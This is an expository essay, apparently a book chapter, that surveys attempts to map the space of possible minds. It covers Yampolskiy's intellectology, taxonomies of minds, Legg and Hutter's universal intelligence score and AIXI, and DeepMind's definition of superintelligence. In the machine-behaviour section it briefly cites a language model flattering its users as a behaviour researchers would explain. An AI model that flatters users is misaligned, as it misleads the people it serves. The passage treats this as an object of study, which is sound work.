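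He proposed to begin by surveying what different minds can do, including internal processes such as recognizing a face. Researchers would then explain those abilities with *virtual machines*, machines made of software. A chess program is an example, since one can describe how it chooses a move without mentioning the chips it runs on.

Research on animals shows why explaining abilities matters as much as surveying them. The University of Cambridge's *Humans. Dolphins. Crows. Chimps. Bonobos. Robots* describes work by the primatologist Kathelijne Koops on chimpanzees, which often use tools, and bonobos, their close relatives, which use almost none. She watched the young of both species play and found that chimpanzees of all ages handled objects more than bonobos did. The two species may therefore differ in tool use partly because they like doing different things, which a list of abilities would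 not reveal.

The computer scientist Jon Doyle made a similar proposal in *The Foundations of Psychology*, where he describes a field he called rational psychology, whose subject is every possible way of organizing a mind. Sloman returned to the idea repeatedly. In *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, he says researchers should study both the requirements that each sort of mind meets and the designs that could meet them.

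Sloman told Ball that his thinking had largely been ignored. Ball disagrees, reporting that several leading AI researchers say the 1984 paper had a catalytic effect. Both can be right, because the phrase "space of possible minds" spread widely but, as Ball also says, the work of mapping that space has barely begun.

### Minds as numbers

In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) treats the general study of minds as a branch of computer science. He defines a mind as an "instantiated intelligence with a knowledgebase about its environment" and considers only minds that actively interact with their surroundings, which excludes any minds that inert objects such as rocks might have. He argues that if materialism is true, accurate software simulations of human and animal minds are possible, and all minds can be treated as programs. A computer stores any program as a string of ones and zeros,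 which can be read as a whole number, so every mind corresponds to a number.

On this basis he proposes a field called *intellectology*. Its researchers would classify minds and work out the least intelligence sufficient for general intelligence and the greatest that physics allows. They would also look for consistent ways to measure intelligence in very different agents, and study self-improving minds and how well a lesser mind can understand a greater one. AI, as the design of new minds, would become a branch of intellectology.

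The first step needs a premise beyond materialism, because minds could be physical without a digital program being able to reproduce everything a brain does. The numbers also mean little on their own, since the same program has a different number in each programming language, and one language usually allows many programs that behave identically.

Yampolskiy suggests that if a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, counts as a mind, the smallest mind may be one with only 22 instructions. But with nothing loaded into it, such a machine has no knowledge of its environment, which his own definition of a mind requires.

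### Are there infinitely many minds?

Yampolskiy's main proof that there are infinitely many minds starts with a mind whose favourite number is N. Copying it and changing the favourite number to N + 1 produces a new mind, provided that knowing one different fact makes a mind different. This step can be repeated without end. In a second version, one mind pauses for a nanosecond after every step of computation, the next pauses for two nanoseconds, and so on. He suggests a third version in which each mind has more sensors or limbs than the last.

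The favourite-number proof certainly counts programs, but it counts minds only if a difference of a single fact makes two minds distinct. Few people would accept that in daily life, since it implies that a woman who learns her new neighbour's name then has a different mind. Yampolskiy notes that this raises very old questions about personal identity. But his proof depends on the strict standard, while his comparison of human minds with dog minds or machine minds uses the ordinary one, by which a mind can learn a fact and remain the same mind.

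The delay makes an even smaller difference, because a mind that reasons identically but more slowly looks like the same design on slower hardware. Yampolskiy points out that speed can matter in practice, since a faster mind would dominate a slower one in the same environment. But one could also use the delay argument to prove that there are infinitely many kinds of pocket calculator, by adding a longer delay each time, and the proof would teach us nothing about arithmetic.

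Both proofs also need unlimited resources. A larger favourite number takes more memory to store, and a computer with B bits of memory has at most 2ᴮ different states, so any physical mind of fixed size can hold only finitely many favourite numbers. The version with extra sensors comes closest to what a map of minds would need, because a new sense can give its owner new abilities. But to prove that there are infinitely many kinds of mind, it would have to show that adding sensors keeps changing those abilities in ways that matter.

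Infinity is also a problem for the common claim that the majority of possible minds are more intelligent than human minds. Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016) draw this conclusion in *Artificial Fun* on the grounds that people can run only a limited number of the possible cognitive algorithms. In an infinite set, "majority" has no meaning until someone chooses an order or a probability distribution. For example, half of the whole numbers seem to be even when they are listed as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. The list 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on also eventually includes every whole number, but no more than a third of its entries are even at any stage.

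The same goes for minds. There may be infinitely many cleverer than any person, but by the delay argument there are also infinitely many that are slower and no cleverer. Yampolskiy's agenda includes finding how minds are distributed along the number line, so he treats the distribution as unknown. That also undercuts his expectation that intellectology will highlight the "inhumanity of most possible minds." Even if the distribution were known, a fact about most possible minds might not hold for the ones engineers build, because engineers do not pick programs at random.

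### A list of every mind

Since programs correspond to whole numbers, Yampolskiy says that a simple procedure could generate every mind. It would go through the numbers in turn and keep those that encode minds. He acknowledges that checking each number is the hard part, because Rice's theorem rules out any general method for deciding such questions about what programs do. He proposes an arbitrary time limit on each check.

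That remedy conflicts with his second proof that there are infinitely many minds. If the limit is one hour, a mind that pauses for two hours after every step would do almost nothing during the check, and the procedure would discard it. The procedure would also discard every slower version of that mind, so the list would leave out infinitely many of the minds that the delay argument was meant to prove exist.

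A more careful procedure could retest rejected programs for two hours, then four, and so on. This would find every mind that eventually gives evidence of being one, if examiners could agree on what counts as evidence. Reaching that agreement is the more serious difficulty, because his definition does not specify how much knowledge a program needs or how to recognize intelligence in one that communicates in no known language. A Turing test would not solve this, since only minds that can pass as human would pass it.

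Sloman's proposal avoided this difficulty because it did not divide the world into minds and non-minds. Yampolskiy describes this approach approvingly and presents his own work as a further step toward Sloman's goal, but his list requires classifying every program as either a mind or not a mind.

He also infers from the list that no mind could ever be completely destroyed, since its number could always be used to generate it again. By the same reasoning, a fire at an archive could not destroy an unpublished novel, because the text would still appear in a list of all possible texts. But the fire would destroy the knowledge of which text was the novel, and nobody could find it in the list without already knowing what it said.

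### Can a lesser mind understand a greater one?

Yampolskiy argues that there are some minds that humans can never fully understand. A human mind has a finite number of possible states, and because there are infinitely many minds, some have far more states. He then applies the *pigeonhole principle*, which says that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. If understanding another mind required a separate state of one's own for each of its states, a person trying to understand one of these larger minds would have to represent at least two of its states in the same way.

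People can understand a machine without examining each of its possible states. A counter with a billion billion binary digits, many times the number of synapses in a brain, would have 2 to the power of a billion billion states. Yet anyone who can add one understands it completely and, given enough paper, can work out which reading follows any other. An ordinary laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 137 billion bits, so its memory has about 2 to the power of 137 billion possible states. Engineers understand that memory because all the cells work alike and a short description covers them.

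A better version of the argument counts descriptions instead of states. A person can grasp only finitely many different descriptions. If there are infinitely many minds, some must share a description, so the person could not tell them apart. This follows, but it may not matter much, because those minds might differ only in a memorised number too long for anyone to read. To show that people would miss something important, one would have to show that some mind's important behaviour has no description short enough for a person to grasp. Such minds may well exist, but the pigeonhole principle does not prove that they do.

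A short description of how a mind works does not always let us predict or explain what it does. The programmers of a chess engine can explain exactly how it selects a move and still be unable to predict the move, because they cannot do the calculation by hand. The developers of a large language model know its design and the value of every parameter, but often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer. A lesser mind may understand how a greater one works without being able to predict its behavior, or the reverse.

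Yampolskiy offers two definitions of understanding, and neither captures this difference. Under the first, two minds understand each other if the same inputs lead them to similar outputs. A woman who always knows that her husband will order the fish, but orders the soup herself, would then not understand him. Under the second, a mind understands another's function if it can predict the other's output with high accuracy. The woman would then understand her husband in this respect, but the chess programmers would not understand their engine, because they cannot predict its moves.

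### One agent in two taxonomies

Yampolskiy collects several writers' schemes for classifying minds without numbering them. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, sorts minds mostly by their bodies. A mind may control one physical or simulated system, several, or a changing number, and a "mindplex" is a group of cooperating units that are themselves minds. J. Storrs Hall compares developing AI systems with people. His *hypohuman* systems fall below human capacity, and his *diahuman* ones reach it in some areas but lack general intelligence. *Parahuman* minds are similar but not identical to human ones, and *allohuman* minds are as capable as people but in different areas. *Epihuman* minds are slightly beyond people, and *hyperhuman* minds are far beyond them.

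In *A Taxonomy of Minds*, a post on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly lists 29 kinds of mind in no order and warns that some entries may contradict each other. They range from a very fast human mind to a vast mind that communicates faster than light, which known physics does not allow. Sloman's scheme, as Yampolskiy presents it, classifies minds by contrasts, such as whether they are serial or parallel, fixed or re-programmable, and able or unable to model others.

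The choice of scheme matters a great deal for a current AI agent, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro trying to repair a software fault in a harness that lets it read files, run commands and see the results.

In Hall's scheme, the agent is probably diahuman, though it might be classed as epihuman on its translations alone and would be classed as hypohuman on its ARC-AGI-3 score from spring 2026 alone. "Diahuman" is a fair summary, but it also fits the chess machine Deep Blue. The scheme therefore puts the two in one class, even though a researcher would most want to compare the breadth of their abilities.

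Sloman's contrasts require more work and return more information.

| Contrast | The software agent |
|---|---|
| Serial or parallel? | Both. It writes one piece of text after another, but computes each piece with many operations at once. |
| Fixed or re-programmable? | Both. The numbers set in training stay the same as it works, but written instructions change what it does. |
| Connected to its environment? | Only through the harness. |
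| Static or dynamic plan? | Dynamic. It can change its approach when a repair fails a test. |
| Able to model others? | Apparently. Language models can pass as human by giving judges what they expect from a person. |
| Self-aware? | Unknown. Researchers have no agreed test. |

The answer is "both" because the agent has several layers, each a virtual machine in Sloman's sense. The agent can change because it includes instructions as well as the trained model. The model itself is fixed, so it carries no lessons from one job to the next unless the harness stores them. Better memory software accounted for much of the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

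The drawback is that the number of classes grows quickly. Fourteen of the fifteen items Yampolskiy lists for Sloman are two-way contrasts, which would allow 2¹⁴, or 16,384, combinations if they were independent. Many of those are probably impossible. Finding out which would be a real discovery about minds, but none of the schemes has done so.

Researchers could test one claim in Kelly's post. He assumes that even powerful minds face trade-offs, so that being better in some respects means being worse in others. Studies of language models seem to suggest the opposite, since models that do well on one test tend to do well on the rest. But those studies compare large models with small ones, and a trade-off would be clearest among models with the same budget. The uneven profile that Burnham found in Claude models may be a small sign of such a trade-off.

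### Programmes that start from observation

Other researchers have taken a more empirical approach. The Spanish computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo has long argued for a *universal psychometrics*, which would extend the measurement of mental abilities from people to animals and machines. He also helped propose an "atlas of intelligence." *Mapping Intelligence*, by Bhatnagar, Alexandrova and colleagues, describes the atlas as a combination of an inventory of systems, a catalogue of behavioural tests and a shared store of results. It would cover plants, robots, corporations, extinct species and teams of people and machines.

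They illustrate the need for the atlas with two existing charts. In one, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan used his own judgement to place a wide range of systems by how humanlike and how conscious they are. The other uses test scores from a 2007 study by Herrmann and colleagues, who gave young children, chimpanzees and orangutans the same battery of tasks. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on physical problems and much better on social ones. This second chart covers only three species of ape, including humans. The atlas is meant to cover as wide a range as Shanahan's chart, with data as solid as the second chart's.

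Bhatnagar and colleagues concede that few test batteries work across species, let alone across animals and AI systems. A chimpanzee may fail a task because it does not care about the reward, and a language model may pass because the answers were in its training data. In both cases the score is accurate but does not measure the ability the test was designed for. The proposal addresses the right problem, since a map of minds needs measurements, but collecting scores in one place would not by itself make them comparable.

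Shanahan is interested in how consciousness is distributed across the space of possible minds. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, a talk he gave while at Imperial College London and DeepMind, Shanahan (2018) defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems and attain goals in a wide variety of environments. He doubts that this requires consciousness, and he thinks that the parts of consciousness that occur together in people could occur separately in machines. For example, a machine might be aware of its surroundings but feel no emotion and be unable to suffer. Drawing on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, he also questions whether there must always be a fact about whether something is conscious. Yampolskiy, by contrast, speculates that consciousness increases with general intelligence. If Shanahan is right, researchers should not expect to infer how conscious a machine is from how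 intelligent it is.

The biologist Michael Levin extends the inquiry below the level of whole animals. He treats the way cells cooperate to build or repair a body as a form of problem solving, and his group has helped make small moving bodies out of frog cells. InCom-UAB's *The Space Of Possible Minds*, an essay in this line of work, starts from the fact that everyone developed gradually from a single cell, and presents language models as only the first of the unfamiliar minds that people will meet. The embryo example supports Sloman's doubts about a single boundary, since nobody can name the day an embryo acquires a mind. It is weaker evidence that cells have anything like a mind, because a process can correct its own errors without understanding anything, as a thermostat does.

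In 2019 Iyad Rahwan and colleagues proposed a field of *machine behaviour*, which would study AI systems much as biologists study animals. They borrowed four questions from the study of animal behaviour: what mechanism produces a behaviour, how it develops, what it is for, and how it evolved. To explain why a language model flatters its users, researchers would examine its internal workings, its training, the commercial use of flattery, and the earlier models and products that its developers copied. This approach does not require a definition of a mind, but because it studies existing machines, it reveals little about the limits of machines that could exist.

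Interest in this wider field is large enough to support institutions such as the Diverse Intelligences Summer Institute at the University of St Andrews, which Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Posthoc Salon* (2022) mentions. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Ball (2026) argues that developments in AI force people to take a wider view of minds, and that they need to stop measuring all other minds against the human one.

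### What intellectology has produced

The first work to apply intellectology to a new question was about boredom, specifically whether people would run out of interesting things to do if they lived for thousands of years or as software. Ziesche and Yampolskiy define a function, fun(x, y), that is true if a mind x can turn a piece of information y into knowledge and either has never done so before, enjoys the process, or both. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes meets both of these last two conditions. When Euler found a different proof some 2,000 years later, he already knew the result, so his proof met only the enjoyment condition. Washing the dishes again meets neither condition.

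The formula conflicts with their own observation that many novelties bore people, since it counts any new information a mind can absorb as fun, including a first look at a page of the telephone directory. They also say they cannot prove that the total amount of fun is infinite, but this follows from their formula if there are infinitely many minds and each can learn at least one new thing. For a single person with an ordinary lifespan, the amount is finite because a lifetime's reading is finite. Whether a very long life would become dull depends on what people find boring, which the formula leaves out.

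Designometry, which Yampolskiy introduced in 2016 as a subfield of intellectology, has more practical uses. It aims to identify an object's maker, or at least to learn something about the maker, from traces in the object. Ziesche and Yampolskiy point out in *Designometry* that several fields already do this separately. Archaeologists study tools and pottery, literary scholars and statisticians attribute anonymous texts, and computer scientists identify programmers by their coding style. Investigators could use such methods to trace a malicious AI system to its developer.

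Ziesche and Yampolskiy hope to extract general rules from these fields and offer one axiom, that an object is an artifact if it contains writing, which they define as communication by means of signs. The axiom is hard to apply where it would be most useful. An investigator who found regular scratches on a rock from another planet would have to know that someone made them to communicate before calling them writing, and that would already show the rock was an artifact. Ziesche and Yampolskiy acknowledge how hard it would be to recognize signs made by an unfamiliar kind of mind. The methods that work, such as the statistical analysis of code, came from the separate fields and do not depend on a theory of all minds.

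Yampolskiy has restated the original argument more than once. The abstract of *The space of possible mind designs* is almost identical to that of the 2014 paper. In *Taxonomies of Intelligence* (2023), he again treats minds as software, surveys the taxonomies and proposes intellectology, which he still calls a nascent discipline. Six of the eight works dated after 2014 in its reference list are by Yampolskiy, alone or with a co-author, and the other two are a physics paper and a news article about GPT-4. The list does not include the papers on fun and designometry.

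All this suggests few others have adopted the name. Yampolskiy is a co-author of both papers that extend the field. Bhatnagar and colleagues cite his 2014 paper for one of its diagrams, but they trace the wider view of intelligence to Sloman and call their own project an atlas. Shanahan and Ball also use Sloman's phrase. Researchers have taken up the questions on Yampolskiy's agenda more than the name, partly because they were already working on them. For example, finding a measure of machine intelligence is one of the field's proposed tasks, but Yampolskiy bases his definition of a mind on a measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007, seven years before he proposed the field.

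## Measuring intelligence on one scale, and whether superintelligence differs in kind

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to place every agent on one scale, from the simplest learning program to a machine far more intelligent than any person. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To turn this into a number, they give more weight to simpler environments, measuring simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity.

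### Kolmogorov complexity

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of ones and zeros is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. A trillion zeros have low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. The record of a trillion coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a trillion bits, since the flips follow no pattern that a shorter program could use.

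Most strings, like the coin flips, can't be compressed much, because there are too few short programs to produce them all. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

A program that takes 50 bits in one programming language may take 500 in another, so a string's complexity depends on the *reference machine*, the idealized computer that runs the programs. But if a 1,000-bit interpreter lets machine A run machine B's programs, a string's complexity on A can exceed its complexity on B by at most 1,000 bits, which is negligible for a trillion-bit string.

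No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Finding it by brute force would require running all the shorter programs to see which print the string, but some run forever, and no general method can identify all of those.

### The universal intelligence score

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns: the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two 50-cent coins each round, and the agent keeps them if it correctly guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head. If they are biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess. Almost any game, puzzle or job fits this form, because an environment can give rewards for anything.

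The universal intelligence score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every computable environment μ, meaning one whose behaviour a program can simulate, including the odds of any random events. V(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect in μ, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, and each extra bit of it halves the environment's weight in the sum.

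They justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, and the score likewise rewards agents that bet on simple patterns.

A toy case with only three environments shows how the sum works. The complexities are unrealistically small to keep the arithmetic easy.

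| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 2 bits | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Maze | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Market | 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.9 |

The specialist scores 0.25 × 1 = 0.250, and the generalist narrowly wins with 0.125 + 0.1 + 0.028, or about 0.253. The same two agents can get different scores on a different reference machine. If Maze takes 2 bits and Coins 3, the specialist scores 0.125 and the generalist about 0.291. If Coins takes only 1 bit and the others stay as in the table, the specialist wins by 0.5 to about 0.378.

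A specialist scores badly when tested across all computable environments. Legg and Hutter argue that the chess machine Deep Blue would score below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, because the crude program would get a little reward in almost every environment. They are less sure how people would score, because much of the human brain is specialized for human senses. They think some learning algorithms might score about as well as people.

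The score depends only on behaviour. Block's imaginary machine, which looks up every reply in a vast table, would score as highly as a thinker that behaved the same way. Legg and Hutter accept this because they think what matters is how well an agent works.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe it as only asymptotically computable, meaning a program can get ever closer to the true value but can't confirm how close it is. A practical test could draw environments at random and use a complexity measure that also counts running time. Hernández-Orallo's C-Test had already done something similar with letter sequences. One item, "a, d, g, j," has a complexity of 9 on its scale, and the next letter is m. A harder one, "a, a, z, c, y, e, x," has a complexity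 of 12, and the next letter is g.

### AIXI

Hutter had earlier defined an agent called AIXI, which gets the highest possible score. It works as follows.

1. It gives every computable environment a starting weight of 2^(−K).
2. After each observation, it raises the weights of environments that predicted the observation well and lowers the others, following Bayes' rule.
3. It works out how much reward each possible plan would earn in each environment, and averages the results using the current weights.
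4. It takes the first action of the best plan, then returns to step 2.

Suppose AIXI is watching coin tosses and only two hypotheses matter. One, with a complexity of 2 bits, is that the tosses are random. The other, with a complexity of 5 bits, is that they repeat the pattern heads, heads, tails. The starting odds are 8 to 1 in favour of randomness. The pattern predicts each toss with certainty, so a single toss that doesn't fit rules it out. Randomness gives each toss a probability of one half, so every toss that fits doubles the pattern's relative weight. After three tosses that fit, the odds are even, and after ten they are 128 to 1 in favour of the pattern.

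Step 3 also determines when AIXI experiments. AIXI presses an unfamiliar button if the information is likely to add more reward later than it gives up by pressing now, and stops experimenting once it has learned enough.

AIXI is optimal in that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights. It can still do worse than another agent in a particular environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who points at twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who says yes wins the note in each of the first twelve rounds, but is shot for saying yes in the thirteenth. An intelligent player will have learned to say yes by then, while a less intelligent player who hasn't seen the pattern may survive.

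Because AIXI relies on Kolmogorov complexity, no computer can run it. Even with the complexities supplied, planning would be impractical. If the agent has two possible actions each turn and the environment has two possible responses, each turn can go four ways, and planning 20 turns ahead means considering 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, sequences for each environment.

Programs can approximate AIXI, but brute-force versions need very rapidly growing computation for steady gains, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and 12 colleagues, including Legg and Hutter. They suggest that training a language model to predict huge amounts of text is itself a limited approximation of AIXI's method of prediction, since predicting data well is equivalent to compressing it. Adding planning would bring such a system closer to the full design. They call the case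 for this neither complete nor conclusive, and note that today's models are still weak at learning continually and planning robustly.

### Objections and replies

The most damaging objection is that an unlucky choice of reference machine can make AIXI behave very badly, as Hutter himself proved with Leike in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). The reference machine fixes AIXI's *prior*, the weights it gives to environments before it has observed anything.

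Suppose the agent has a left button and a right button. Leike and Hutter's method can produce a reference machine that gives a large weight to one hypothesis about the world. Under this hypothesis, the world behaves normally as long as the agent presses left, but gives no reward from then on if the agent ever presses right. Pressing left never provides evidence against the hypothesis, so the agent keeps avoiding the right button. Leike and Hutter call such a prior *dogmatic*.

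If the best possible return is 1, one such prior makes AIXI press the left button as long as it expects a return above 0.1 from doing so. It calculates that pressing the right button would return at most 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09. It may therefore accept a return of 0.11 for its whole lifetime, even if the right button would have returned 1.

Leike and Hutter show that an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score close to the minimum on an ordinary reference machine. They also show that any computable policy, even doing nothing, scores almost the maximum on some reference machine. They conclude that the score is entirely subjective.

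The limit on how much complexity can vary between machines is little help here. A difference of 20 bits is trivial for a trillion-bit string, but an environment of complexity K has weight 2^(−K), so the same 20 bits can change its weight by a factor of about a million. Even a small difference can matter, as in the button example, where the dogmatic machine needs at most 4 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs.

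Legg and Hutter's answer in 2007 was to use only simple reference machines, and they expected the choice among these to matter little for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter agree that their own machines are unnatural, since someone has to build the dogma in. But judging which machines are simple requires another reference machine, and Leike and Hutter report that the best-known attempt to find a natural one failed. Using only simple machines is a sensible rule of thumb and would probably rule out the worst cases, but nobody has proved that it makes the ranking of real agents stable.

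Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. Leike and Hutter describe a modified agent whose average performance eventually approaches the best available, whichever machine is chosen. However, the agent has to try actions that it predicts will very likely be extremely damaging or dangerous.

Genewein and colleagues acknowledge a different worry, that an average over all computable worlds may not be the right measure of a system meant to be useful in this one. One could count only realistic worlds, but someone would have to decide which worlds are realistic. They also suggest choosing a reference machine that favours relevant worlds. This might work, but it deliberately uses the freedom to choose the machine, which Leike and Hutter showed to be dangerous. Majumdar's conclusion that AGI is always relative to a distribution of tasks also applies to the score, because the reference machine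 determines the distribution.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the justification for the weights. Without that justification, 2^(−K) is one of many possible weightings. Some critics also cite the no-free-lunch theorems, but the usual versions apply only when all environments have equal weight.

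AIXI also considers only computable worlds, and it isn't computable itself. It therefore cannot represent another AIXI, or represent itself as a machine that someone might damage or switch off. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2025 extension of the theory that addresses both problems.

### DeepMind's bar for superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI* uses the score as a conceptual scale and does not try to calculate it. On this scale, AGI performs roughly as well as a median person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) ranks far higher, and AIXI is the upper limit, which real systems could approach but never reach. Programs that excel in only one field, such as AlphaGo at the board game Go, do not count as ASI.

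Genewein and colleagues make the definition more concrete by comparing an ASI with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. An ASI would reliably outperform such groups on virtually any task, in a tenth of the time or less.

The imaginary experts have only the technology of 2010. Without a limit like this, people could match any superintelligence by building one and asking it for the answer. The researchers also considered defining ASI as a system that performs no better with help from a large group of people than it does alone. They decided against this partly because the definition might be much harder to meet, since people with their own AI tools might keep improving the system's performance for a long time.

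The definition takes people as its standard, as the definition of an AI-complete problem does. It doesn't use a value of the universal intelligence score because nobody knows the score of one person, let alone that of 20,000 experts. The researchers concede that the definition is also impractical to test, because a proper comparison would occupy thousands of experts for years.

A single number also doesn't show which tasks an agent is good at. Genewein and colleagues note that two agents with similar scores below the maximum may have very different abilities, and they expect progress to be uneven. A system could reach the threshold in mathematics and software years before it does in fields that depend on slow experiments.

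A large enough group of human-level systems might qualify as an artificial superintelligence (ASI). Twenty thousand experts working for ten years do 200,000 person-years of work. If the work could be divided perfectly, 200,000 copies of a human-level system could do it in one year. Copies of a program are quick to make and can share what they learn directly. Genewein and colleagues allow an ASI to be a collective of millions of copies, though they regard it as an open question how many kinds of problem such groups could solve.

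### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes three forms that superintelligence could take.

- **Speed superintelligence** can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
- **Collective superintelligence** consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organization.
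- **Quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

Bostrom explains quality superintelligence by comparing people with other animals, which lack complex language. A chimpanzee whose brain ran a thousand times faster would presumably still be unable to learn algebra. Similarly, a quality superintelligence might be able to do things that people could not learn to do even if they thought much faster.

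DeepMind's bar tests for speed and lets a system make up for ordinary quality with numbers. The universal intelligence score doesn't reward speed itself, because the agent and the environment take turns and the environment waits as long as the agent needs. A person and a simulation of that person running a million times faster would make the same choices and get the same score. Extra computing power raises the score only if it leads to better choices, for example by letting an agent plan further ahead when its time per move is limited. Legg and Hutter deliberately left efficiency out of their definition, arguing that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller.

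Yampolskiy compares human and higher intelligence with a diagram of overlapping sets of problems, one each for people, animals, computers and universal intelligence. Animals share some human abilities, such as understanding natural scenes by sight. Computers can work with numbers and amounts of data too large for an unaided person. The set for universal intelligence contains all the others, and he describes a universally intelligent agent as one that outperforms all other agents over all possible environments.

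No agent can do best in every computable environment. Suppose one world gives the maximum reward forever if the agent's first move is left and nothing if it is right, while another does the reverse. No agent can do best in both, because it must choose its first move before it knows which world it is in. Leike and Hutter prove more generally that for any policy, however foolish, no other policy does at least as well in every computable environment and better in some. AIXI has only the best weighted average across these environments. The universal set makes more sense as a collection of problems that various agents could solve than as one that a single agent could master.

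Yampolskiy adds that if people could give human minds more memory and run them on faster hardware, the result would essentially be a universal intelligence. This can't be exactly right if universal intelligence means AIXI, because faster hardware doesn't make an uncomputable agent computable. But the claim suggests he sees the gap between human and universal intelligence as largely one of speed and memory.

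### Deutsch's universality argument

The physicist David Deutsch goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that people are already *universal explainers*, able to understand anything that anyone can explain. On this view, quality superintelligence in Bostrom's sense is impossible, although a machine could think much faster than a person and remember more.

Deutsch compares people to universal computers. Early calculating machines could each do only a limited range of jobs, but a universal computer can compute whatever any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks that people crossed a similar threshold for explanations and that other animals did not. If so, the comparison with chimpanzees fails, because there is no higher threshold for people to cross. Where speed or memory is the obstacle, people can use pencils, paper and computers.

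The part of this argument about computation is sound. With enough time and paper, a person can carry out any program by hand, including a superintelligent machine's. But carrying out a program isn't the same as understanding it, as Searle argued with his Chinese Room. A language model that uses a trillion parameters for every fragment of a word needs roughly two trillion arithmetic steps per fragment. At one step a second, a person would need about 63,000 years to produce the first fragment, and might still not understand why the program produced it.

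Deutsch therefore also needs to assume that everything a greater mind could understand has an explanation that people can break into steps and follow. The history of science offers some support. Students now learn calculus in a year, though nobody knew it before the seventeenth century, and their brains are no better than their ancestors' were. But such examples include only ideas that people have managed to understand, so they cannot rule out ideas that people could never understand. The chimpanzee comparison shows that there was at least one threshold below people but leaves open whether there is another above them, and the pigeonhole argument does not establish one either.

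A counterexample would need a rich structure that no explanation short enough to read in a lifetime could capture. Patternless strings don't qualify because, although they have no short description, they contain nothing to understand.

Deutsch could reply that a short approximate explanation is often good enough. Meteorologists explain a storm without describing every molecule of air. Genewein and colleagues point out that there is no general way to know in advance how good a shorter, approximate description can be. The only sure way to find out is to try the candidates. Whether every important subject has a short explanation is therefore partly an empirical question, and neither Deutsch nor Bostrom can settle it by definition.

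### What is possible in principle and in a lifetime

Bostrom and Deutsch disagree more about what a mind can do by itself than about what people could eventually achieve. Bostrom distinguishes a system's *direct reach*, what it can do itself, from its *indirect reach*, which includes what it can do by first building something better. He argues that all three forms of superintelligence have the same indirect reach, because any of them could in time create the others. People also have this indirect reach if they can build any one of the three.

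"In principle" is a very generous standard because it ignores limits on time and resources. Yampolskiy notes that a mind with infinite computing resources could solve any problem by brute force, whereas real minds have to use shortcuts and accept answers that are good enough. In principle, a patient clerk with unlimited paper can compute anything the fastest computer can, but the difference in speed matters enormously to anyone who wants a cure for a disease within their lifetime.

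Suppose that a cure depends on connecting two of a million published findings, and that anyone who reads the two together will see the connection. There are about 500 billion pairs, so a person who checked one pair a second without stopping would need about 16,000 years. Sixteen thousand people could finish the search in a year, and a machine that checked a billion pairs a second could finish it in just over eight minutes. The machine's search requires no understanding beyond a person's, but an observer who saw only the answer might well attribute it to a higher quality of mind.

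Adding people speeds up a search because they can divide it up, but it helps much less when each step depends on the one before. A calculation of a trillion dependent steps would take a person about 32,000 years at one step a second, and more people would hardly shorten it. In such cases a speed superintelligence could get results that no human organization could match, even if a person could follow each step.

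Current AI may be superhuman in speed and memory but confined to human ideas. Genewein and colleagues discuss the "abstraction barrier," a hypothesis from their coauthor Alexander Lerchner that systems trained mostly on human writing can recombine human concepts but may be unable to discover new ones. They imagine a modern model trained on the usual amount of text, but text containing only the scientific knowledge that existed before Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model could reason its way to general relativity.

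A model given only pre-Newtonian science probably couldn't come up with relativity, but neither could any one person of that time. That step took many people more than two centuries, with the help of new instruments and experiments. A fairer comparison would give the model similar tools and many cooperating copies. In 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested a less extreme test: whether an AI system could come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had in the early 1900s. He said that the systems of the day could not.

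Researchers may be able to run a version of this test by training a model only on texts from before a chosen date and seeing whether it finds later ideas. They would have to keep every trace of those ideas out of the training data. They would also have to choose a discovery they could ask about without revealing the crucial concept, because finding that concept is the hardest part.

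## What logic and complexity theory rule out

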